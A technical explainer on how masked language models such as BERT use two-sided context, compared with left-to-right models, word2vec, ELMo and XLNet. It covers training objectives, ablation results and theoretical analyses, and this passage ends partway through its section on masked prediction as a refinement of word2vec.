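# How Masked Language Models Use Context, Compared with Left-to-Right Models and word2vec

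## What word2vec, left-to-right models and masked models predict

A masked language model is a neural network trained to predict words that have been hidden in a passage, using the remaining words on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Left-to-right models, such as the GPT series, predict each word from the words before it. They are also called autoregressive or causal models. word2vec, a much simpler model that a Google team published in 2013, learns one list of numbers for each word from the few words that tend to surround it.

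Word2vec, left-to-right models and masked models all turn words into vectors, which are lists of a few hundred numbers or more. Words with similar uses tend to end up with similar vectors. The numbers start out random and training adjusts them to improve the model's predictions, so the content of a vector depends on what the model had to predict and which words it could use to do so. There are three common accounts of what makes masked models different. The first is that the difference comes from mixing left and right context in every layer, the second is that masked models are a refinement of word2vec, and the third is that left-to-right models lack only access to later words. Choosing between these accounts requires knowing exactly what each model predicts.

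The unit these networks read is the token, a word or a piece of a word. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and a rarer word such as "flightless" becomes two of them, "flight" and "less". In the following pair every word is common enough to count as one token:

- The bank was steep and muddy.
- The bank was closed on Monday.

Devlin and Chang (2018) used the same ambiguous word in *Open Sourcing BERT*, the blog post that announced the model, with the examples "bank account" and "bank of the river". In the pair above, everything before "bank" is also identical, and everything that settles its meaning comes afterwards.

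### word2vec: one stored vector per word

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) proposed two versions of word2vec. Continuous bag of words (CBOW), the version closer to masked prediction, predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. In the paper's tests, it worked best with four neighbours on each side. Skip-gram predicts each neighbour from the word in the middle.

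Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, writes out the arithmetic. Each word $w$ in the vocabulary has two vectors, an input vector $v_w$ for when it serves as a neighbour and an output vector $u_w$ for when it is a candidate answer. For a target word $w_O$ with $C$ neighbours $w_1,\dots,w_C$, CBOW computes

$$h = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} v_{w_c}, \qquad p(w_O \mid w_1,\dots,w_C) = \frac{\exp(u_{w_O}\cdot h)}{\sum_{w}\exp(u_w\cdot h)}$$

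and training minimises the loss $-\log p(w_O \mid w_1,\dots,w_C)$. The fraction is a softmax, a function that turns a set of scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the first sentence the neighbours of "bank" are "The", "was", "steep", "and" and "muddy", so $h$ is the average of five vectors. If "bank" gets too low a probability, the update moves its output vector towards $h$ and moves the input vectors of the five neighbours towards the output vector of "bank". Words with too high a probability get pushed the other way.

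So word2vec does use context from both sides, but words outside the window have no effect. Word order inside the window has no effect either, because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up paper on skip-gram, calls indifference to word order an inherent limitation of word representations. Once training ends, each word also has the same stored vector in every sentence, called a static vector. The vector for "bank" combines the riverbanks and lenders in the training text, and it is the same in both example sentences.

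The window matters least of these limits because its size can be changed. Mikolov and colleagues used the entire sentence as context for their best phrase model, but the model still had only one vector for "bank". CBOW does compute a different average $h$ for each of the two sentences. But $h$ represents only the words around "bank", and people usually discard it after training and keep the word vectors.

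The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, which can contain a hundred thousand to ten million words. To avoid computing this sum, Mikolov and colleagues introduced negative sampling, which trains the model to distinguish a real word–context pair from a few pairs with random words. This approximation reduces the computation needed for training but does not change how the model uses context.

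### Attention, and prediction from left to right

BERT and GPT are both transformers, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer starts much as word2vec does, by looking up a stored vector for each token. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token and can use the vectors of other tokens to do so. The result is a token vector, which is specific to one token in one text at one layer.

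Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. From the current vector at each position $i$ the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ by multiplying with learned matrices. The output at position $i$ is a weighted sum of values:

$$z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. CBOW gives every neighbour the weight $1/C$. Here the weight depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$, so "bank" can take a lot from "muddy" and little from "and". The layer then adds the attention output to the vector that came in (a residual connection) and passes the sum through a small network that treats each position separately. Attention by itself ignores order just as CBOW does. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each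 initial vector a second vector that encodes its position.

The original Transformer, a translation system, had an encoder and a decoder. In the encoder, each position could attend to every other position, which is called bidirectional attention. In the decoder, each position could attend only to itself and earlier positions, which is called causal attention. The decoder enforces this by setting the scores for all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. BERT is an encoder and GPT is a decoder, but their designs are nearly the same apart from this restriction.

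Causal attention suits a model that predicts the next token. For a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ the left-to-right loss is

$$L_{\text{left-to-right}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the first GPT paper, trained a 12-layer decoder on this objective with passages of 512 tokens. The sum covers every token, so a single pass over the text yields a prediction to learn from at every position. The terms also add up to the log probability of the whole text, which is why such a model can write: it draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it and repeats.

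A left-to-right model uses the vector at each position to predict the next token. At "bank" it has to predict "was", and at "was" it has to divide probability among "steep", "closed" and other possible continuations, because the two example sentences are identical up to that point. The vector for "bank" depends only on that token and the ones before it, so it is exactly the same in both sentences at every layer, regardless of the model's size or training time. The vectors first differ at the fourth token. An earlier sentence about a river would give the model context it could use to interpret "bank".

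A left-to-right model can still use the full sentence at the last position, which can attend to everything before it. The vectors at "muddy" and "Monday" can therefore reflect which kind of bank the sentence is about, but the model cannot go back and revise the vector at "bank". Radford and colleagues relied on the last position when they adapted GPT to classification, feeding the last token's final-layer vector to the classifier.

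### Why prediction cannot simply run both ways

Predicting every word from all the others at once would let a model use later words as well as earlier ones, but it fails in a network with several layers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) explain in *BERT* that each word could indirectly "see itself".

Suppose a transformer with bidirectional attention has to predict "bank" at the second position of "The bank was steep and muddy", with the whole sentence as input. The answer is sitting in the input, so one has to stop position 2 from attending to itself. For a single round of attention that is enough. With two rounds it is not:

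1. In the first layer, position 2 gathers information from "The", "was", "steep", "and" and "muddy", and gets nothing from "bank". Meanwhile position 3, "was", gathers information from its own neighbours, and "bank" is one of them.
2. In the second layer, position 2 attends to position 3. The vector there now contains traces of "bank", and the answer has come back by a detour.

Training would reward the network for copying the word along this route, and the network would learn almost nothing about language. Left-to-right models don't have this problem because information only flows forwards, so no vector up to position $t$ depends on token $t+1$. CBOW doesn't have it either, because it averages only once and the target is not among the words it averages. Wibisono and Wang (2023) derive a formal link between CBOW and masked prediction in *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous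 Word Experts*. They remark that, for this reason, adding masks to CBOW would leave its objective unchanged.

A two-sided model that predicts all words in one pass can leak a word into its own prediction in two ways. Neighbouring vectors can pick up information about the word in one layer and return it in the next, and residual connections carry the word's own vector straight up through the layer. *Fast and Accurate Deep Bidirectional Language Representations for Unsupervised Learning* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that avoids both leaks. In every layer, the keys and values are still computed from each token's stored vector plus its position, and only the queries change from layer to layer. The query at position 2, used to predict "bank", starts from the position alone, so the residual connections have no "bank" vector to carry up. The vector that "was" offers never picks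 up anything from "bank", so it can't return that information to position 2.

This design is faster than a masked model, which needs a separate pass, with a different word hidden, to predict each word of a sentence. On 20-word sentences, Shin and colleagues' model took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while a masked model of the same size took about 125. The drawback is that every layer uses the same context-free vectors. No layer can use representations of "was" or "muddy" that earlier layers have refined using context, and this layer-by-layer refinement is a large part of the benefit of a deep transformer.

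### context2vec and ELMo: two directions kept apart

Before BERT, researchers got context from both sides of a word by running two LSTMs, one reading in each direction, and joining the results. An LSTM reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read.

Melamud, Goldberger and Dagan (2016), in *context2vec*, started from CBOW and replaced the window average. One LSTM reads from the start of the sentence up to the target word, a second reads from the end back to it, and neither reads the target. A small network then combines the two summaries:

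$$c_i = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LSTM}_{\rightarrow}(w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}) \oplus \mathrm{LSTM}_{\leftarrow}(w_n,\dots,w_{i+1})\big)$$

Here $\oplus$ joins two vectors end to end, and MLP is a network with one nonlinear step. Training uses word2vec's negative sampling to bring $c_i$ close to the vector of the missing word. Melamud and colleagues call the new context representation the "only (yet crucial)" difference from CBOW.

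The effect shows in the words that context2vec places closest to a gap. For "This ___ is due", they include "item", "fact-sheet" and "offer". For "___ is due not just to mere luck, but to outstanding work and dedication", they become "it", "success", "this" and "victory". The relevant words are far outside CBOW's usual window. Word order also affected the stored vectors. The nearest neighbours of "flying" were "gliding", "sailing" and "diving", while skip-gram with a two-word window gave "flew" and "fly". The team picked these examples, but context2vec also clearly beat averaged word vectors in its tests on sentence completion, word substitution and word senses.

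context2vec yields a good description of the gap in "The ___ was steep and muddy", but the word that fills the gap still has one static vector. ELMo, by Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, includes the word itself. It consists of a forward language model and a backward one, and training maximises the sum of their log probabilities:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big(\log p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}) + \log p(t_k\mid t_{k+1},\dots,t_N)\Big)$$

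The forward and backward models each predict only words they have not yet read, so the target word does not leak into the input. Devlin and colleagues call the two models independently trained, which overstates the separation a little. Peters and colleagues trained them together, with shared initial token representations and a shared output layer but separate LSTMs.

ELMo has two LSTM layers in each direction, which gives five vectors per token: the initial one, two forward and two backward. In the two example sentences, "bank" has the same initial and forward vectors. Its backward vectors differ because the backward model has already processed "muddy" in one sentence and "Monday" in the other. ELMo joins the forward and backward vectors at each layer and takes a weighted sum over layers, with weights learned separately for each task. Peters and colleagues added the resulting vectors to existing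 systems, keeping ELMo's own weights frozen, and improved results on all six tasks they tried. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.8.

The vector for "bank" thus depends on the words on both sides, but its two halves are combined only at the end. When the backward model uses "was steep and muddy" to predict the word before it, it has no access to anything further left.

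### Masked prediction and BERT's recipe

Masking solves the self-seeing problem by removing the answer from the input. If position 2 holds a placeholder, attention can run in every direction through as many layers as one likes, and no route leads back to "bank" because the word isn't there. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of hidden positions and $x_{\setminus\mathcal{M}}$ the text with placeholders at those positions. In the form that Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, use, the masked loss is

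$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}\log p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus\mathcal{M}})$$

The loss sums over hidden tokens only. The vector at a visible token can therefore contain information about that token without harm, because the model is not scored on predicting it. Visible tokens still affect training. When the hidden word is "steep", the network has to predict it from "The bank was ___ and muddy", and a vector at "bank" that has already absorbed "muddy" helps it do so. A masked model can therefore learn to give "bank" different vectors in the two sentences without being directly trained to tell riverbanks from lenders. How far it actually does so has to be measured.

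The formula differs from the left-to-right loss in two ways. First, the model predicts token $i$ from the vector at position $i$, whereas a left-to-right model uses the vector at position $i-1$. Second, when several tokens are missing, the model predicts each one from the visible text without using its guesses for the others, so the terms do not add up to the probability of the whole text.

Hiding words has a drawback. In later use the text is intact, and the placeholder that featured in every training example never appears. Devlin and colleagues tried to soften the mismatch. They chose 15% of the tokens at random for prediction, and then treated each chosen token in one of three ways. Take "steep" in the first example:

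- In 80% of cases a placeholder replaces it: "The bank was ___ and muddy".
- In 10% a random token replaces it: "The bank was apple and muddy".
- In 10% it stays as it is, and the network must still predict it.

In a 512-token passage, the network predicts about 77 tokens. About 61 of these are replaced by placeholders, 8 are replaced by random tokens and 8 are left unchanged. Any visible token might be wrong, and might be one the network has to predict, so the network needs useful vectors even at ordinary-looking positions. The unchanged tokens also train the network to make the vector at a position reflect the word that is there.

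Devlin and colleagues found that the mixed recipe made little difference after further training on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy was 84.2% with the recipe and 84.3% with placeholders every time. The difference was larger when they used frozen vectors to find names of people and places in news text, where the mixed recipe scored 94.9 and placeholders alone scored 94.0. This fits the purpose of the mixture, since frozen vectors cannot adapt to intact text. Shin and colleagues nevertheless argue that running an intact sentence through BERT without further training gives poor results because the objective puts so little weight on visible tokens.

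The masking rate need not be 15%. A higher rate gives more predictions per pass but leaves less text to base them on. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% and found no single best one. Larger models tended to do better with more masking, as did document search models of every size.

BERT also had a second objective, now of less interest, of predicting whether one passage followed another in the source or came from elsewhere. Devlin and colleagues attributed most of BERT's advantage to its two objectives and the two-sided context they allow. In support, they reported that a matching left-to-right model scored lower on every task they compared.

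### Getting results out of the vectors

Comparisons between these models depend on how researchers use the vectors after training. In fine-tuning, they add a small output layer for one task and continue training the entire network on labelled examples. This takes much less computation than the original training. Starting from the trained BERT model, Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any result in their paper within an hour on one of Google's AI processors. But fine-tuning changes the vectors, so a good score afterwards is only indirect evidence of what information they contained before.

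A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a token's vector, such as whether "bank" means a riverbank or a lender, while the network itself stays frozen. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the vector contains that information in an accessible form, but this doesn't prove that the network uses it. With word2vec or a left-to-right model, a probe at "bank" could not classify both example sentences correctly, because it would receive the same vector for both. A probe at the last token of the left-to-right model might well classify both correctly.

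Tasks that concern a whole sentence need a single vector for it, which pooling produces from the token vectors. Radford and colleagues used the last token's vector. Devlin and colleagues put a special token at the start of every input and used its vector, but warned that it means little as a sentence vector before fine-tuning. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues averaged all the token vectors. Each vector in that average can draw on the full sentence if the model uses bidirectional attention, whereas with causal attention most draw on only the part of it up to their own token.

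## The case that two-sided context in every layer makes the difference

Devlin and colleagues designed BERT to combine left and right context while computing a token's vector, rather than afterwards. They suggested, as an intuition without proof, that a deep two-sided model is "strictly more powerful" than a left-to-right model or two one-directional models with their outputs joined, as in ELMo. The best reason to believe this is that a left cue and a right cue can together settle something that neither settles alone.

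### When neither side is enough

Take four sentences:

- It is true that the plan worked.
- It is true that the plan failed.
- It is false that the plan worked.
- It is false that the plan failed.

The plan worked in the first and the last. Suppose a probe has to determine whether the plan worked from the vector at "plan". Neither the left cue ("true" or "false") nor the right cue ("worked" or "failed") helps on its own, because each of these words occurs with one success and one failure. The answer depends only on whether the two cues agree, a pattern known as exclusive-or.

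Let $a$ be $+1$ for "true" and $-1$ for "false", and let $b$ be $+1$ for "worked" and $-1$ for "failed". The vector at "plan" from a forward model is some function $f(a)$, and the one from a backward model is some function $g(b)$. A linear probe on the joined vectors computes a score

$$s(a,b) = u\cdot f(a) + w\cdot g(b) + c$$

and answers "worked" when the score is positive. Because the two sides only add up,

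$$s(1,1) + s(-1,-1) = s(1,-1) + s(-1,1).$$

A correct probe would need two positive scores on the left of this equation and two negative ones on the right, which is impossible, so any probe can get at most three of the four sentences right. Making the forward and backward models bigger doesn't help, since the equation holds for any $f$ and $g$.

One layer with access to both cues is enough. Attention brings $a$ and $b$ into the vector at "plan", and the small network that follows computes $\max(0, a+b)$ and $\max(0, -a-b)$. These add up to 2 when the cues agree and to 0 when they don't, so a linear probe now succeeds. Later layers can also use the result.

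Question answering has the same structure. For SQuAD, Devlin and colleagues put the question before the passage in one input. They scored each token as a possible start of the answer by taking the dot product of its vector with a single learned vector. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a passage reading "Thom Yorke is the singer of Radiohead" and a question asking who that singer is. At "Thom", a forward vector can reflect the question but not the rest of the passage, while a backward vector can reflect "is the singer of Radiohead" but not the question. The answer again depends on whether the two agree, and a sum of two separate scores can't test for that. Devlin and colleagues raised a version of this objection to joined models, and added that training two models takes twice as much compute.

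A good objection is that the two units from the toy case could also take the joined vectors as input, since those vectors together contain both cues. ELMo's users did something similar when they fed its vectors into further networks. So joining the directions late need not lose information, provided each one-directional model has kept the relevant cue.

BERT's layers learn to combine left and right context during pretraining, from 3.3 billion words of text. A layer added later for one task starts from random weights and has only that task's labelled examples to learn from, sometimes a few thousand. The claim that combining both sides in every layer matters is therefore a claim about pretraining, and it needs to be tested by experiment.

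### BERT's ablation

The original evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. Devlin and colleagues trained a masked model and a left-to-right model on the same text with the same settings. Both had 12 layers, and neither used BERT's next-passage objective. They also tried adding a two-way LSTM on top of the left-to-right model during fine-tuning to give every token access to later words.

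| Model | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Left-to-right | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Left-to-right with two-way LSTM | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

MNLI (short for MultiNLI), QNLI, MRPC and SST-2 belong to GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In MRPC, it decides whether two sentences mean the same, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive. F1 on SQuAD measures the overlap between the predicted and the correct answer.

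The masked model scored higher on every task, but its margin varied widely. On SQuAD it led by 10.1 points, and adding the LSTM to the left-to-right model closed 7.1 of them. A new layer trained on SQuAD's roughly 100,000 labelled questions could therefore make up most of the deficit. The remaining 3.0 points are better evidence that the network learned something extra from pretraining with two-sided context.

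On MNLI, QNLI and SST-2 the gaps were at most 1.8 points. These tasks need only one vector for the whole input, and a left-to-right model can take it from a position that comes after all the text. MRPC doesn't fit this pattern. Its gap was 9.0 points, but it has only about 3,600 training examples, so the result may be noisy. *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (Artetxe, Du and colleagues, 2022) later reported a gap of 2.7 points on MRPC between models of about this size.

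The masked model has far fewer predictions to learn from in each pass, and Devlin and colleagues found that it converged slightly more slowly than the left-to-right model. Its MNLI accuracy was still higher almost from the start of training.

The ablation covers only one model size, though this is less of a worry since Artetxe and colleagues found that the masked advantage persisted up to 6.7 billion parameters. A more serious limit is that the left-to-right model kept its causal mask during fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues kept the mask because removing it made results worse, as the network had never trained without it. The two models therefore differed both in what they had learned and in which words their tokens could use at test time, and we can't tell from the scores how much each difference mattered. Devlin and colleagues also argued against combining separate left-to-right and right-to-left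 models, but they did not train a right-to-left model to test this.

### Deep mixing against joined directions

*Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks* (Baevski, Edunov and colleagues, 2019) came closer to such a test. Its model has one stack of transformer layers that reads forwards and another that reads backwards. The model combines them only in a final attention layer, which predicts each word from the forward vectors before it and the backward vectors after it. Neither set of vectors contains information about the word being predicted, so the model can predict every word without placeholders. The layer that combines the directions is pretrained too, unlike the LSTM in BERT's ablation.

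The best version of this late combination averaged 78.6 on GLUE, compared with 75.2 for GPT, 79.6 for the 12-layer BERT and 81.9 for the 24-layer BERT. It scored 93.5 on finding names in news text, higher than the 24-layer BERT's 92.8. Baevski and colleagues also found that training the two directions to predict a word jointly worked better than training each to predict it separately.

The two-stack model can be compared only loosely with the 12-layer BERT, because it had about 330 million parameters, three times as many, and trained on different text. It still scored slightly lower on GLUE despite its size, which is some evidence in favour of deep mixing. But almost all of the deficit comes from three tasks that compare a pair of sentences. The two-stack model trailed by 5.2 points on MRPC and by 2.4 and 2.7 points on the other two. It was level or slightly ahead on the remaining tasks.

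Those three tasks have between 2,500 and 5,700 training examples each. We would expect this if deep mixing in pretraining means the network doesn't have to learn combinations from so few labels. Baevski and colleagues gave a different explanation, that BERT trains on pairs of passages and their model did not. Both explanations could be true, and the scores don't distinguish between them.

A smaller experiment kept the architecture fixed. *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022) describes a BERT-style network trained on both forward and backward prediction, switching between them by changing only the attention mask. On average, it scored higher on GLUE than a forward-only version but lower than a version trained with masking. The thesis attributes the lower score to the network never having used full attention. This agrees with Devlin and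 colleagues' view, although the masked version also had a different training objective.

### XLNet and the independence objection

Yang and colleagues accepted that two-sided context matters but thought masking was a poor way to get it. They objected to the mismatch that placeholders create, and to BERT predicting each hidden token independently of the others. If both words of the name are hidden in "New York is a city", BERT has to predict each of them from "is a city" alone, so its prediction of "York" makes no use of "New". If half the training sentences had "New York" and half had "Los Angeles", the best BERT could do is give "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each in the first gap, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each in the second. The probability of "New Angeles" would then be one half times one half, or one quarter. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023)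 says this independence assumption "clearly does not hold for language".

Even predictions for one gap at a time can be inconsistent with each other. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) shows this by counting free values. With a vocabulary of 10 words, the probabilities of all two-word texts have $10^2 - 1 = 99$ free values. A left-to-right model specifies 99: nine for the first word, and nine for the second word after each of ten possible first words. A masked model specifies the first word given the second and the second given the first, which takes 90 free values each, or 180 in total. Training does not force these to agree with any single distribution over texts.

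Guessing several missing words independently is a real fault when a model is writing text, but it does less damage when the model is used to produce vectors. Each of BERT's predictions can be correct given the visible words. At a masking rate of 15%, "New" remains visible about 85% of the time when BERT has to predict "York", so BERT can learn that the two words belong together. Yang and colleagues' more careful version of the objection is about efficiency. For the same hidden words, their method trains on every dependency that BERT's does, as well as additional ones among the hidden words.

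Their alternative, XLNet, predicts tokens one at a time in a random order. For an order $z$ drawn from all the possible orders of a text with $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{XLNet}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_{z_t}\mid x_{z_1},\dots,x_{z_{t-1}}).$$

For "The bank was steep and muddy", the prediction order might begin "muddy", "was", "The", "bank". The model predicts "bank" from the three words before it in that order, including "muddy" from the end of the sentence. The words keep their actual positions, and only the attention mask changes. Over many orders, the model learns to use context from both sides of each token.

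This avoids the self-seeing problem because a vector can draw only on tokens that come earlier in the order, so the context used to predict "bank" contains no information from "bank" itself. But the network still needs to know which position it is predicting, so XLNet computes two vectors per token. The content vector includes the token itself and serves as context for other tokens. The query vector includes the position but not the token, and is used to make the prediction. The query vectors are dropped after pretraining, which leaves an ordinary transformer. Unlike the context-free vectors in Shin and colleagues' model, XLNet's content vectors take in more context at each layer.

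Predicting every token in random order made training slow, so Yang and colleagues trained XLNet to predict only about the last 14% to 17% of the tokens in each order, using the rest as context. This is close to the 15% that BERT predicts.

XLNet beat BERT, but much of the gain came from using Transformer-XL, a transformer that can reuse vectors from the preceding stretch of text. On SQuAD 2.0, a version with some unanswerable questions, the 12-layer BERT had an F1 of 76.3. Transformer-XL with BERT's masked objective reached 79.6, and XLNet reached 81.0 or 81.3, depending on how many tokens it predicted. On MNLI the corresponding scores were 84.3, 84.9 and 85.6 or 85.8. Changing the objective therefore added 0.7 to 1.7 points to the scores of a masked model that already had two-sided context.

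Later work shows that the two objectives are closer than the dispute suggests. Consider the moment in a random order when $m$ tokens are still to come. The next one is equally likely to be any of them. Averaging over orders therefore amounts to hiding a random set $\mathcal{M}$ of $m$ tokens and predicting each from the visible ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_{z_t}\mid x_{z_1},\dots,x_{z_{t-1}}) = \sum_{m=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{|\mathcal{M}|=m}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{M}}\log p(x_i\mid x_{\setminus\mathcal{M}})\right].$$

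The right-hand side is masked prediction with a masking rate that varies from one token to the whole text. Masked diffusion models, which write text by filling in placeholders over several steps, are trained this way, and *DUEL* (2026) describes them as models trained under uniformly random ordering. BERT's fixed rate corresponds to one part of the sum. A model treats hidden words as independent only when it fills several gaps at once, since the masked loss in this form does not assume independence.

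The equality holds only if predictions depend on which tokens are visible, not on the order in which they appeared. *Understanding and Accelerating the Training of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) states this condition and notes that in practice random-order models still use causal attention along the chosen order, while masked diffusion models use full attention. In *Any-Order GPT as Masked Diffusion Model* (2025), a GPT-style network trained on random orders learned much more slowly at first than the same network trained from left to right.

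### What theory has proved

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Look Ahead or Look Around?*, offer what they call the first theoretical comparison of masked and left-to-right pretraining. They imagine a table with a row for every possible context and a column for every possible target token. Each entry is how often that context and token occur together. They replace the usual loss with a simpler one, which makes training equivalent to compressing a normalised version of this table into vectors of length $t$. The best compression keeps only the normalised table's $t$ largest singular values, which measure the strength of its separate patterns.

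Their main theorem bounds the error of a linear classifier on the resulting frozen vectors:

$$\text{error} \le c_1\sum_{j>t}\sigma_j^4 + c_2\,\alpha.$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the $j$-th largest singular value, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, and $\alpha$ is the probability that a context and its target belong to different classes. Zhang and colleagues assume $\alpha$ is negligible. The bound is then low if the discarded singular values are small, which happens when contexts of the same class share many targets.

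To compare the objectives they use a toy language with $r$ classes and texts of $s$ tokens, in which every position in every class has its own separate set of words. A left-to-right model always predicts the fifth word from the first four and the sixth from the first five. Since these positions have no words in common, the two contexts never share a target, and the table for each class falls into unconnected pieces. A masked context with gaps at positions 5 and 12 has targets in both places and so connects the pieces. For $j$ between $r+1$ and $rs$, the left-to-right singular values are all 1, while the masked ones are

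$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-\rho)}{s\rho\,(s-1)}}$$

for masking rate $\rho$. With 20 tokens and 15% masking this is 0.55, and its fourth power, which enters the bound, is 0.09.

The result is weaker than it looks because a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. In the toy language, all singular values beyond the first $rs$ are also zero for both objectives, so the bounds coincide once the vectors have at least $rs$ numbers. With two classes and 20 tokens, $rs$ is 40, while the vectors in BERT's smaller version have 768 numbers. Real languages also reuse words across positions, which would connect left-to-right contexts as well. Zhang and colleagues found a higher average similarity between texts in a masked model trained on real data, which they treat as a sign of better connection. But vectors can be similar on average for reasons unrelated to meaning.

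In the proof, the advantage comes from having targets at varied positions, and context on both sides plays no part. Zhang and colleagues applied this by training a left-to-right model to predict words further ahead as well as the next one. Its average GLUE score rose from 74.1 to 76.0, without any access to right-hand context. Some of the advantage people credit to two-sided context may therefore come from the variety of prediction targets. Another theorem supports using left-to-right models to generate text, because masked training at a fixed rate never prepares a model for short prefixes.

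Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, find no such difference between the objectives. They study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without further training. A masked model predicts one example's answer from all the others, while a left-to-right model uses only the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues prove upper bounds on the excess error that shrink at the same rate for both as the training data grows. In their experiments on learning simple functions, a masked model performed about as well as a GPT-2-style one.

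However, their proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same source and that the network ignores their order. Under these assumptions, later examples only add more of the same kind of information. The joint-conditioning argument is about sentences such as "It is false that the plan failed", where the left and right cues supply different information.

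## The case that masked prediction is a refinement of word2vec

BERT and CBOW are both trained to predict a missing word from the words around it. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, describe how to get from word2vec to BERT in four steps. The first step splits rare words into pieces, so that the vocabulary is small enough to compute the full softmax. The second replaces the window with the whole sentence. The third replaces the dot product between two word vectors with a stack of attention layers. The fourth adds data and computing power. On this view, BERT learns which words tend to occur together, as word2vec does, but in more detail.

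The third step contains nearly everything distinctive about a transformer, so whether masked prediction is a refinement of word2vec depends on how much difference that step makes. That question has an exact answer for a single layer of attention.

### One layer of attention as a weighted CBOW

Wibisono and Wang analyse a simplified masked model. It has one layer with one attention head, or set of attention weights, whereas BERT has several heads in each layer. Every step after the attention is linear, and the model hides one word at a time.

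Let $x_j$ be the word at position $j$, $v_{x_j}$ its stored vector and $p_j$ the vector for the position. The hidden position $m$ holds a placeholder, so its vector starts as $v_{\text{mask}}+p_m$. The residual connection keeps that vector and attention adds a weighted sum to it:

$$z_m = v_{\text{mask}} + p_m + \sum_j \alpha_j\, M(v_{x_j}+p_j)$$

Here $M$ is a learned matrix and the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to one. The remaining steps are linear, so together they amount to taking the dot product of $z_m$ with some vector $r_k$ for each candidate word $k$. Write $u_k = M^{\top}r_k$, $g_k = r_k\cdot v_{\text{mask}}$ and $D_{km} = r_k\cdot p_m$. Because the weights add up to one, the last two terms can move inside the sum, and the score of candidate $k$ becomes

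$$s_k = \sum_j \alpha_j\,\big[u_k\cdot(v_{x_j}+p_j) + g_k + D_{km}\big].$$

CBOW's score is $\sum_j \frac{1}{C}\,u_k\cdot v_{x_j}$ over the words in the window. Both models turn scores into probabilities with a softmax, so for a hidden word $b$ the two losses have the same shape:

$$L_{\text{CBOW}} = -\frac{\sum_j \omega_j\,\xi_{jb}}{\sum_j \omega_j} + \log\sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_j \omega_j\,\xi_{jk}}{\sum_j \omega_j}\right)$$

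$$L_{\text{masked}} = -\frac{\sum_j \theta_j\,\chi_{jb}}{\sum_j \theta_j} + \log\sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_j \theta_j\,\chi_{jk}}{\sum_j \theta_j}\right)$$

Only two terms differ:

| Term | CBOW | One masked attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of position $j$ | $\omega_j = 1$ inside the window, 0 outside and at the gap | $\theta_j = \exp\big((v_{x_j}+p_j)^{\top}A\,(v_{\text{mask}}+p_m)/\sqrt{d}\big)$ |
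| Similarity to candidate $k$ | $\xi_{jk} = u_k\cdot v_{x_j}$ | $\chi_{jk} = u_k\cdot(v_{x_j}+p_j) + g_k + D_{km}$ |

The matrix $A$ combines the key and query matrices. Multiplying out the exponent in $\theta_j$ gives four parts: one depends on the visible word alone, one on the visible word and the gap's position, one on the visible word's position alone, and one on both positions. The layer can therefore give more weight to informative words, to the word just before the gap, or to a certain word only when the gap is in a certain place. In the similarity, $g_k$ makes candidate $k$ more or less likely in general, and $D_{km}$ makes it more or less likely at position $m$.

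The rest of CBOW is still there. Each visible word separately gives every candidate a score, and the model averages these scores. Wibisono and Wang call this a mixture of experts, where each visible word is an expert and the attention weights determine how much it counts. The query comes from the placeholder, so the weights do not depend on the hidden word, and the model must use the same weights to compare all candidates.

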